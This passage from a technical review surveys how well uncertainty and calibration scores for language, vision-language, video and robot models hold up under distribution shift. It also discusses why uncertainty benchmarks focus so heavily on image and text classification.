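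| Score | 1–2 characters | 25–85 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.12 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The probability of the whole answer is a good score for very short answers but a much weaker one for long answers, where agreement is clearly better. The columns also differ in question type, because the shortest answers come mostly from multiple-choice questions. The results also depend on how quality is measured. The model used to judge quality for this table compares the meaning of each answer with the reference, which may favour scores that also compare meanings. When Vashurin and colleagues scored translations with a different quality measure, no method was clearly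 best.

The two language models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, are small by current standards. Vashurin and colleagues suggest this may be why asking the models to check their own answers failed, since earlier work found that it helped with much larger models.

LM-Polygraph doesn't pair a familiar test set with a shifted one, so it shows which scores find bad answers but not whether they still do so after a shift. Its biography task covers English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese, but mostly uses a different model for each language. GPT-4, which labels the claims as true or false, agreed with people on 98 percent of a sample of English claims and 89 percent in each of the other languages. A lower result in Arabic could therefore come from the model, the language or the labels.

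### Very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind it, asks each model to state its confidence and calculates a calibration error:

RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b/n) · (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

This resembles the expected calibration error (ECE), but squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results of 18 February 2026, which predate today's leading models.

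| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |

The better models have much lower calibration errors, but higher accuracy alone could explain most of the difference, even if these models are no more cautious. A model that stated 85 percent confidence on every question would have a calibration error of about 81 percent at Nova Pro's accuracy and 51 percent at Claude Opus 4.6's. The two models' actual errors are 80 and 46 percent.

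The exam also exaggerates overconfidence in two ways. First, its builders rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the filtering creates some of the overconfidence measured in those models, as it does on ImageNet-A. Second, some reference answers may be wrong. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had wrong reference answers. If a tenth of all the reference answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly and with complete confidence would still have a calibration error of at least 10 percent. Even so, calibration errors near 50 percent are too large to dismiss.

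### New languages and new subjects

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can still choose the data used to fit a confidence correction, then test the correction on different data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) does this with nine open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Their method learns from whether a model's answers agree, so it doesn't need correct answers. For each practice question, the model answers twice, and the researcher records 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. A single 0 or 1 is a poor estimate of how consistently the model answers that question. But if the model answers 100 questions with a similar internal state and the pairs agree on 70 of them, 0.7 is a reasonable estimate of its consistency on such questions. The method learns to predict this rate from the model's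 internal state, then uses a second group of practice questions to correct the predictions. Once the method is trained, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

The language test uses mathematics problems in eight languages. Zollo and colleagues fitted the method on one group of languages, such as the Romance ones, and tested it on the rest. The ECE was 0.14 for plain token probability and 0.08 for the agreement-based method. Averaged over the language and subject shifts, it was 0.175 for token probability and 0.110 for the agreement-based method.

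The results for new subjects show how much of the benefit remains. "Same set" means the practice and test questions came from the same collection.

| Confidence score | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | General questions, same set | General questions, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| Agreement-based method | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
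| Token probability, corrected by agreement | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The experiment shows that a correction fitted on the practice questions loses accuracy on new questions, as temperature scaling does in image classification. In mathematics, the agreement-based method lost nearly all of its advantage over plain token probability, and correcting the token probabilities made them worse. The scores that use no practice questions barely change, because the shift is between the practice and test questions. The experiment therefore does not show whether language models become worse calibrated on material missing from their own training.

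The method also improves calibration more than ranking. When practice and test questions came from the same set, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.685, compared with 0.655 for token probability and 0.836 for agreement among 100 samples. For a developer who can generate many answers to each question, agreement is still a much better guide to which answers a person should check.

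### Unclear photographs and unclear questions

A model that answers questions about images can be uncertain because the photograph is blurred, because the question is vague, or because the two don't fit together. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether uncertainty scores respond to each of these causes. It starts from photographs that blind people took, each with a question, ten answers from crowd workers, and reasons why the answers might differ. Experts selected 150 clear cases, 150 with a poor image, 150 with a poor question, and 122 in which the image and question don't fit together, such as when the question could refer to several objects in the picture.

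Scores are AUROCs for telling each kind of unclear case from clear ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, semantic entropy reached 0.85 on poor images, 0.89 on poor questions and 0.80 on mismatches. Mismatches were the hardest to detect for eight of the nine models tested. One detector trained specifically for image-and-text models reached 0.90 on poor images but only 0.54 on mismatches, close to chance.

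Some of this success may come from the length of the answers. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 71 percent of the questions with poor images, compared with 3 percent of those with clear images, and a refusal such as "The label is too blurry to read" is longer than an answer such as "Pepsi". Answer length alone separated questions with poor images from those with clear ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best score based on repeated answers reached only 0.67 for this model and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This weakness in the scores does not necessarily reflect a fault in the models, because refusing to read an unreadable label is the right response.

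A further test uses 462 questions about artificial scenes of coloured shapes. Wang and colleagues altered the images or questions and looked for right answers that became wrong. Speckled noise did this to 40.9 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about attributes such as colour. The rise in uncertainty from the clean to the altered version separated these failures from the other cases with a median AUROC of only 0.60. The uncertainty on the altered version alone did better, at 0.69, and is more practical because a system in use has no clean version for comparison.

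VLM-UQBench tests data uncertainty, so it doesn't show how the scores respond to a sharp photograph of an object the model has never learned about.

### Confidence on damaged images

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce BENCH-C in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. It applies 19 types of damage at five levels to the images in 849 multiple-choice questions. The answer options stay the same, so the researchers can compare a model's probabilities before and after the damage. They tested 13 models.

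They chose questions on which three small models changed their answers as the damage increased, so the error rates don't measure how often damage causes mistakes in general. Within this set, 23 percent of the answers that were right on clean images became wrong.

For each answer, Sui and colleagues measure the gap between confidence and correctness:

C = | 1[answer is right] − confidence |

An answer given with 0.9 confidence has a gap of 0.1 if it is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. The last column of the table follows from the reported average changes in C.

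| Answer on the clean image, then on the damaged one | Share of cases | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 39.9% | Fell by 0.019 |
| Right, wrong | 12.0% | At least 0.68 in the wrong answer |
| Wrong, right | 4.8% | At least 0.52 in the right answer |
| Wrong, wrong | 43.2% | Fell by 0.006 |

The second row is the most worrying. When damage turned a right answer into a wrong one, the average gap grew by 0.679. Confidence on the clean image can't exceed 1, so confidence in the new, wrong answer must have averaged at least 0.679. The fourth row shows that confidence in answers that stayed wrong hardly changed.

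Accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average because 12.0 percent of answers became wrong while 4.8 percent became right, so the accuracy loss alone understates how many answers changed. Sui and colleagues argue that many of the corrections are unstable changes rather than better reading of the image.

They also propose a single robustness score, which combines the change in C with penalties for misplaced certainty and hesitation. The score adds little when choosing between models, because its rank correlation with the plain loss of accuracy is about 0.97 across the 13 models. The breakdown in the table is therefore more useful than the total.

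### Missing frames and spoken questions

A researcher can remove information from a video by showing the model fewer frames. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. When the model was given six frames instead of about 18, its average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, and its confidence calculated from token probabilities rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't detect when it lacks evidence.

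That conclusion is too strong for this comparison, because calibrated confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames. Six frames were nearly enough, since accuracy fell by only 1.1 points with the prompt used for token probabilities and by 3.8 points with the one for stated confidence. Accepting only answers with a stated confidence above 0.71 worked as a threshold should, because the system answered 54 percent of the questions instead of 64 percent and its error rate stayed at about 9 percent.

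Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Ortiz took all six frames from one half of the video.

| Frames | Accuracy | Confidence from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 0.872 |

With only the first half, accuracy fell by 5.1 points and confidence by 1.0, so the model's average overconfidence nearly doubled, from 4.7 to 8.8 points. But 5.1 points is only about 15 questions, and the result needs repeating with a newer model and more questions.

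*UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) covers spoken questions as well as images and video. Its score combines how far apart the sampled answers are in the model's internal features with the average of 1 − p across those answers, where p is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The score reached an AUROC of 0.895 and 0.812 on two sets of spoken questions and 0.812 on a video set. Semantic entropy was almost as good on speech, at 0.891 and 0.810, but clearly worse on video, at 0.731.

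These are ordinary test sets, so the comparison doesn't show whether the score still works on a noisy recording or an unfamiliar accent. Lau and colleagues added noise to images, but they kept the model's answers fixed to check whether the score depended on the image at all. Adding traffic noise to the same recordings at several levels would be a simple test of confidence under shift.

### Systems that act

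A system that takes actions can cause a distribution shift itself, even in a familiar kitchen or code base. A wrong answer to one test question doesn't change the next question, but if a robot's gripper knocks over a cup, its camera then shows a cup on its side, which may never have appeared in the training demonstrations. The same can happen with language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model runs commands or browses the web to reach a goal. If an agent edits the wrong file, every later test runs on code that contains the mistake.

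A simple calculation shows how quickly these errors can grow. Suppose a robot makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. If it recovers at once, the expected number of bad steps is εT. If the first mistake puts it off course for the rest of the task, the expected number is

Σₜ [ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ ] ≈ ½ εT²

where t runs from 1 to T and the approximation holds while εT is small. With ε at 1 percent and 50 steps, this gives about 11 bad steps instead of 0.5. With 100 steps, it gives 37 instead of 1. Real robots fall somewhere between these cases because they can recover from some mistakes.

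Calibration at each step of a task is not enough, just as it is not enough at each moment of a forecast path. A robot that is 99 percent confident and 99 percent right at every step completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 61 percent of the time. A supervisor needs to know the probability that the whole task will succeed before the agent does any damage, such as deleting a database.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests them in simulation by changing the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the layout of objects, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the wording of the instruction. In some cases, modest changes reduced the success rate from 95 percent to below 30 percent. Changes to the camera position and starting pose were among the most harmful. Changes to the instruction did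 little harm, but further tests suggested that the models often ignored the instruction altogether. The benchmark scores only success, so it measures robustness but not uncertainty.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) compared a policy's confidence with how often it completed the task. Confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress, so it is worth checking during the task as well as at the start. Averaging the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction improved calibration. However, if a policy ignores its instructions, as some in *LIBERO-Plus* seem to, rewording them can't reveal its uncertainty. Running both the calibration test and *LIBERO-Plus* on the same policies would show whether confidence falls when the camera moves.

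The distinction between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty is less stable for language-model agents. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) that an agent can often reduce its uncertainty by gathering more information. If a user asks an agent to "book the usual hotel", the agent can't learn from more training which hotel that is, but it can find out by asking the user. A useful uncertainty score should therefore help the agent decide whether to ask, search, continue or stop.

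*SAUP* (2024) combines the uncertainty of an agent's steps into one score for the whole run, giving more weight to steps where the agent seems to have strayed from the task. It tests whether the score separates right from wrong final answers to questions. Scoring the whole run suits agents better than scoring the last step alone, but testing the score against final answers doesn't show whether the agent could have stopped in time.

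Researchers can't answer this by computing retention curves from saved runs either, because the calculation is valid only if correcting one prediction leaves the others unchanged. If a person corrects an agent at step 10, everything the agent sees from step 11 onwards may change, so the researcher has to run the rest of the task again.

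## Why uncertainty is tested so little outside image and text classification

When Malinin and colleagues introduced the Shifts Dataset in 2021, they complained that researchers developed most new methods for uncertainty and robustness on small tables from the public UCI repository or on image classification sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added that few researchers had tried their methods on WILDS or on ImageNet variants such as ImageNet-A, which also consist mainly of images.

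A year later, in the paper that extended the dataset, Malinin and colleagues described the habit as one of "image and text classification", although their three examples are all image collections. The earlier wording is more accurate about tables. Researchers did test uncertainty on tables, but usually on small ones whose training and test rows came from the same source.

Neither paper gives a count, and a team offering a new dataset has a reason to stress the need for it, so the claim needs checking against other evidence.

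### Studies of which datasets researchers use

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) comes closest to a count, ranking datasets by how often they appear in the work it reviews. For calibration and OOD detection, the most common were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, all of them image datasets. For regression, researchers mostly used UCI tables. The ranking supports the claim that uncertainty is tested little outside image and text classification for the years up to 2021, although it doesn't show how far ahead the image datasets were.

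A much larger study covers machine learning as a whole. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. For each of 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis, they measured how unevenly papers used the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

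G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of papers that use dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average of the xᵢ. A value of 0 means that papers use all the datasets equally, and a value near 1 means that nearly all of them use the same one. Koch and colleagues multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small numbers of datasets. If 70 papers use one dataset and 10 papers use each of three others, the corrected coefficient is 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015.

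They also found that in most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets created for a different task. Uncertainty research fits this pattern, since CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were created for object recognition.

The study does not count uncertainty papers separately. It also found no significant difference between computer vision and the full sample in how concentrated dataset use was, so reusing popular datasets can't by itself explain why images dominate.

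Researchers in other fields also rely on a few popular datasets. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of driving recordings. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a table of diabetes records from the Pima, a Native American people, that researchers have used thousands of times as a toy classification task. Through reuse, a field tends to keep the datasets it began with, and research on neural network uncertainty probably began with images because the networks did so well on them.

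No one seems to have published a count of uncertainty tests by type of data. Koch and colleagues published their records, and the website labelled datasets by type, such as images, text or graphs. A researcher could start from those labels but would still have to pick out the papers that measure uncertainty.

### Whether the claim still holds

Recent software also focuses on images. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a free library for training models and scoring their uncertainty. The library has 37 ready-made dataset entries, 31 for images and six for tables. One of the six loads a group of tables, so this count slightly understates their share. But all 19 entries listed as corrupted, shifted or out-of-distribution are images. Someone who wants to test uncertainty on a shifted table has to find and prepare the data, and the five rival libraries in the comparison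 supply no datasets of this kind. Lafage and colleagues acknowledge their focus on computer vision, though they also demonstrate the library on time series and on the sentiment of short texts.

Several method papers from 2026 make similar choices:

- Xie and colleagues tested their calibration method on small images, including damaged CIFAR images, and on multiple-choice questions.
- Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, mention speech among the main uses of transformers. They tested their own method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film reviews and a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical.
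- *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) represents uncertainty by a set of possible probability distributions. Its tests cover both CIFAR collections and 64 tables, but it splits each table at random, so the tables contain no deliberate shift.

These examples illustrate the habit but can't show how common it is. Hofman and colleagues' short overview of uncertainty benchmarks is another example. For distribution shift, it cites the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, a later study of Bayesian methods, and OpenOOD. It lists no benchmark devoted to tables, molecules, translation or speech.

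The claim is still too broad for 2026. MUBen scores uncertainty for molecules, LM-Polygraph for language-model answers, and Beemelmanns and colleagues for 3D object detection with damaged inputs and in a new city. The imbalance has lasted longest in papers that propose general methods for estimating uncertainty, where one would most expect varied tests.

Narrow tests can also favour the wrong method. Hofman and colleagues compared methods on active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next. On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network that chose the examples where its probabilities for the top two classes were closest, and most did worse than one that chose examples at random. But on the image dataset CIFAR-10, ensembles clearly beat the ordinary network. Hofman and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from one type of data.

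Lafage and colleagues report a similar reversal on CricketZ, a time-series dataset. An ensemble of four networks was slightly less accurate than a single network (87.3 percent against 88.2) and had a higher expected calibration error (0.080 against 0.036). Neither test involved a deliberate shift, but both give a reason to doubt that the good results of ensembles on images carry over to other data.

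### Causes that more data or more work could remove

Nobody seems to have measured how much each possible cause contributes to the gap. Some causes would disappear if researchers shared more data or ran more tests, but others would remain until researchers decided what a good uncertainty estimate should do.

Shifted data often belong to companies or hospitals that restrict access to them. Malinin and colleagues write that large medical and financial tables are hard to obtain, and they offer their weather table partly as a substitute. They think it poses similar difficulties, because some climates have few weather stations, just as some groups of patients have few records, and conditions drift over time. The table is a reasonable substitute in those respects, but the physics of the weather is the same everywhere, while two hospitals may diagnose or treat the same patient differently.

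Medical labels are also expensive. Seven experts marked the lesions on each of the French brain scans in the Shifts collection, and Malinin and colleagues note that the same expert may mark a scan differently on another day. Privacy rules prevent other researchers from accessing some scans, such as those from Lausanne.

Restricted access to data can't explain most of the lack of uncertainty testing on tabular data. WhyShift uses public census records with large, realistic shifts and could have reported calibration from the same predictions, but its main results leave it out.

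Uncertainty is convenient to test on images. The library by Lafage and colleagues downloads the data, applies the corruptions and creates the standard splits, and it lets a researcher switch from one image set to another without changing the training code. Pretrained image models are just as easy to obtain. A researcher using hospital records might spend months getting permissions and cleaning the data before training anything.

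Publishing habits add to this advantage. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers gain legitimacy by reporting results on recognised benchmarks, while careful work on datasets gets less credit than new algorithms. A reviewer who knows what counts as a good score on corrupted CIFAR images can quickly judge a new method tested on them, but has little to compare with a score on an unfamiliar tabular dataset.

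Limited computing power is a weaker explanation, since boosted trees train quickly on an ordinary computer. Tabular datasets are also easy to obtain in bulk, and *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* uses 64 of them. Researchers lack a small, widely recognised set of tabular datasets with distribution shift. Adding the Shifts weather data and WhyShift to a popular library, with fixed splits and published baseline scores, could do much to fill this gap.

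The robustness benchmarks WILDS, TableShift, DrugOOD and GOOD do not assess uncertainty, although Malinin and colleagues point out that researchers could use the WILDS datasets to do so. Of the ten WILDS datasets, six contain images, three text and one molecules.

For classifiers, this is the easiest cause to remove, because the models already produce probabilities. But benchmark organisers have to ask for them from the start. If they collect only predicted labels, nobody can calculate calibration without rerunning the model.

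Uncertainty is probably tested so little because the researchers who study robustness and those who study uncertainty ask different questions. Robustness researchers mostly compare ways of training a model, and accuracy is enough for that. Uncertainty researchers compare ways of estimating confidence and have their own standard datasets.

Uncertainty is also tested little in some image models, as Lehmann and colleagues found for satellite images. The type of data may therefore matter less than whether a dataset belongs to the few standard collections that uncertainty researchers use.

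### Causes that need new definitions

A person can see that a blurred dog is still a dog, but nobody can tell just by looking at an altered table row whether its label still holds. Suppose someone raises the blood pressure in a patient's record from 120 to 170. If the change represents a faulty measuring device, the recorded outcome still applies, but if it represents a patient with higher blood pressure, the risk of a stroke is greater and the recorded outcome may be wrong. Replacing a single atom in a molecule creates a different compound, so a chemist has to measure its properties again.

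The same question applies to the advertising records that Ovadia and colleagues randomised. Keeping the old labels makes sense if the random entries represent recording errors, but less sense if they represent new kinds of users, who might click on different advertisements.

Benchmark builders can partly avoid this obstacle by holding out data from a later year, another region or a new molecular scaffold instead of corrupting the inputs. Where a formula determines the answer, as in the artificial ship data, they can recalculate it for any conditions. In speech, they can add noise to the audio because the correct transcript stays the same.

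To build a benchmark of damaged tables, the builder first has to specify which columns are measurements and how the instruments fail. The builder also has to check the severity of the damage, because nobody can tell by looking at a row whether it has lost too much information to predict from. The builder could do this as Li and colleagues did for LAION-C, by training a separate model on damaged rows. If that model predicts well, the rows still contain enough information, but if it fails, the cause could be either lost information or a weak model.

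Regression has no equivalent of an unseen class. A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label for a picture of an airplane, but every weather record has a correct temperature, and a temperature model can output −40 °C even if no training example was colder than −10 °C. A value outside the training range is therefore shifted data, for which the model should give a good prediction or a wide interval.

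This rules out one kind of test, but researchers can still check whether an uncertainty score identifies unfamiliar inputs, as disagreement among models did for the polar weather rows. Many tabular datasets also have classes as targets, so a diagnostic model could be given a patient whose disease was absent from its training data.

When a model predicts numbers, it is not settled which unfamiliar inputs deserve a warning. In classification, an input from an unseen class always justifies one because every available label is wrong. But a model may predict the temperature at a new polar station to within half a degree, so the benchmark builder has to choose whether to test detection of new conditions or of errors above a stated limit, such as one degree.

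**Measures that assume one label and one probability.** Many methods define uncertainty over a fixed list of classes. *Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) compares classification to a trial in which one advocate argues for each possible class. Each advocate has an opinion about the class probabilities, and the model's uncertainty comes from doubt within those opinions and disagreement between them. Three possible diagnoses need only three advocates, but a 20-word translation drawn from a vocabulary of 30,000 has more than 10⁸⁹ possible word sequences, too many to give each one an advocate.

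Hofman and colleagues likewise write that most uncertainty methods assume that outcomes are either numerical or come from a finite list, so language models need special treatment. Graphs are difficult for a different reason. Standard methods treat examples as independent, but the items in a graph are linked, so a model's uncertainty about one item depends partly on its neighbours.

A lack of suitable measures is a poor explanation for the gap in tables. Interval coverage and CRPS already exist for numerical predictions, and the library of Lafage and colleagues includes several scores for them. Researchers can use error-retention curves even for complex outputs such as brain scans.

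A score that researchers can calculate may still not be the one that users need. With more reference translations per sentence, fewer good translations would be counted as errors, but no amount of data would show whether a doctor needs an uncertainty estimate for each voxel, lesion or patient.

Concept shift can make a model's probabilities wrong without any sign in the inputs. Suppose a model estimates whether people earn more than a certain amount. In its training data, 80 percent of 40-year-old teachers with a degree do, but in a new region only 30 percent do. If nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two places, the model will give these teachers a probability of 0.8 in both, which is calibrated where it was trained but 0.5 too high in the new region.

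Benchmark builders can still test uncertainty here, even though the old labels are misleading, because they can collect new ones. WhyShift has correct labels for every region. It is harder to decide what the model should have done. A method given only the old data and an identical row from the new region has no basis for lowering its confidence. A benchmark that rewarded low confidence on all such rows would favour models that are underconfident in their training region.

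A fairer test would give the model some labelled examples from the new region and measure how quickly its confidence adjusts. Hofman and colleagues use a suitable format, a data stream in which the model predicts each example before learning its answer. After the inputs changed abruptly, the estimate of knowledge uncertainty rose briefly and then fell as the model learned, while the estimate of data uncertainty stayed high. Only the inputs changed in this case, so the result doesn't show how the estimates respond to concept shift, but researchers could test that by changing the relation between inputs and answers.

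### Older traditions in other fields

Part of the gap may come from looking in the wrong literature. The Brier score, now used in machine learning, was proposed in 1950 by the meteorologist Glenn Brier for judging weather forecasts. Since the early 1990s, major weather centres have also run ensembles of simulations from slightly different starting conditions and checked whether the spread of the results matches the size of the errors. In 2004, the member countries of the OECD agreed that models used in chemical regulation should have a "defined domain of applicability", a stated range of compounds for which their predictions are reliable. Speech research also has a long tradition of noise tests and confidence scores.

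A count restricted to machine-learning papers would miss much of this work. Malinin and colleagues give an example of poor exchange between fields. Translation researchers had already tested robustness on MTNT, a dataset full of slang, emojis and other unusual language, but uncertainty researchers had not used it to see whether models could detect the shift.

New benchmarks are still needed alongside the older traditions. A weather centre can check its forecasts every day against what happened, but good results at familiar stations don't show how a learned model would behave in a climate absent from its training data. Chemists can use a domain of applicability, much like OOD detection, to identify compounds for which predictions may be unreliable, but this doesn't show whether a stated 90 percent interval still covers 90 percent of measurements outside the domain.

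Combining the approaches would probably take less work than starting again, because meteorologists have well-tested scores for probabilistic forecasts and machine-learning researchers have experience in deliberately creating distribution shifts. There are already some signs of exchange. For example, Hofman and colleagues' software can work with WeatherNext 3, a machine-learning weather model.

### General-purpose models

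Separate tests for each type of data may also become less important as single models handle more types. Many current models accept text, images and sound and reply in words. Because the replies are in words, a researcher can measure uncertainty the same way for every kind of input, by asking the model how confident it is or by comparing several of its answers to the same question.

That would simplify the choice of score, but it wouldn't show that the score works equally well everywhere. Semantic entropy, for example, did much better on speech than on video in the tests by Lau and colleagues, so a developer would still need results for each kind of input.

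Specialised models are also still used for many of the tasks in this gap. Boosted trees were among the best methods on TabReD's industrial tables, and a ship operator who needs a power estimate every minute has little reason to ask a language model for it. The operator needs to know how wrong the estimate could be in a storm, and a chatbot's calibration on exam questions provides no evidence about that.
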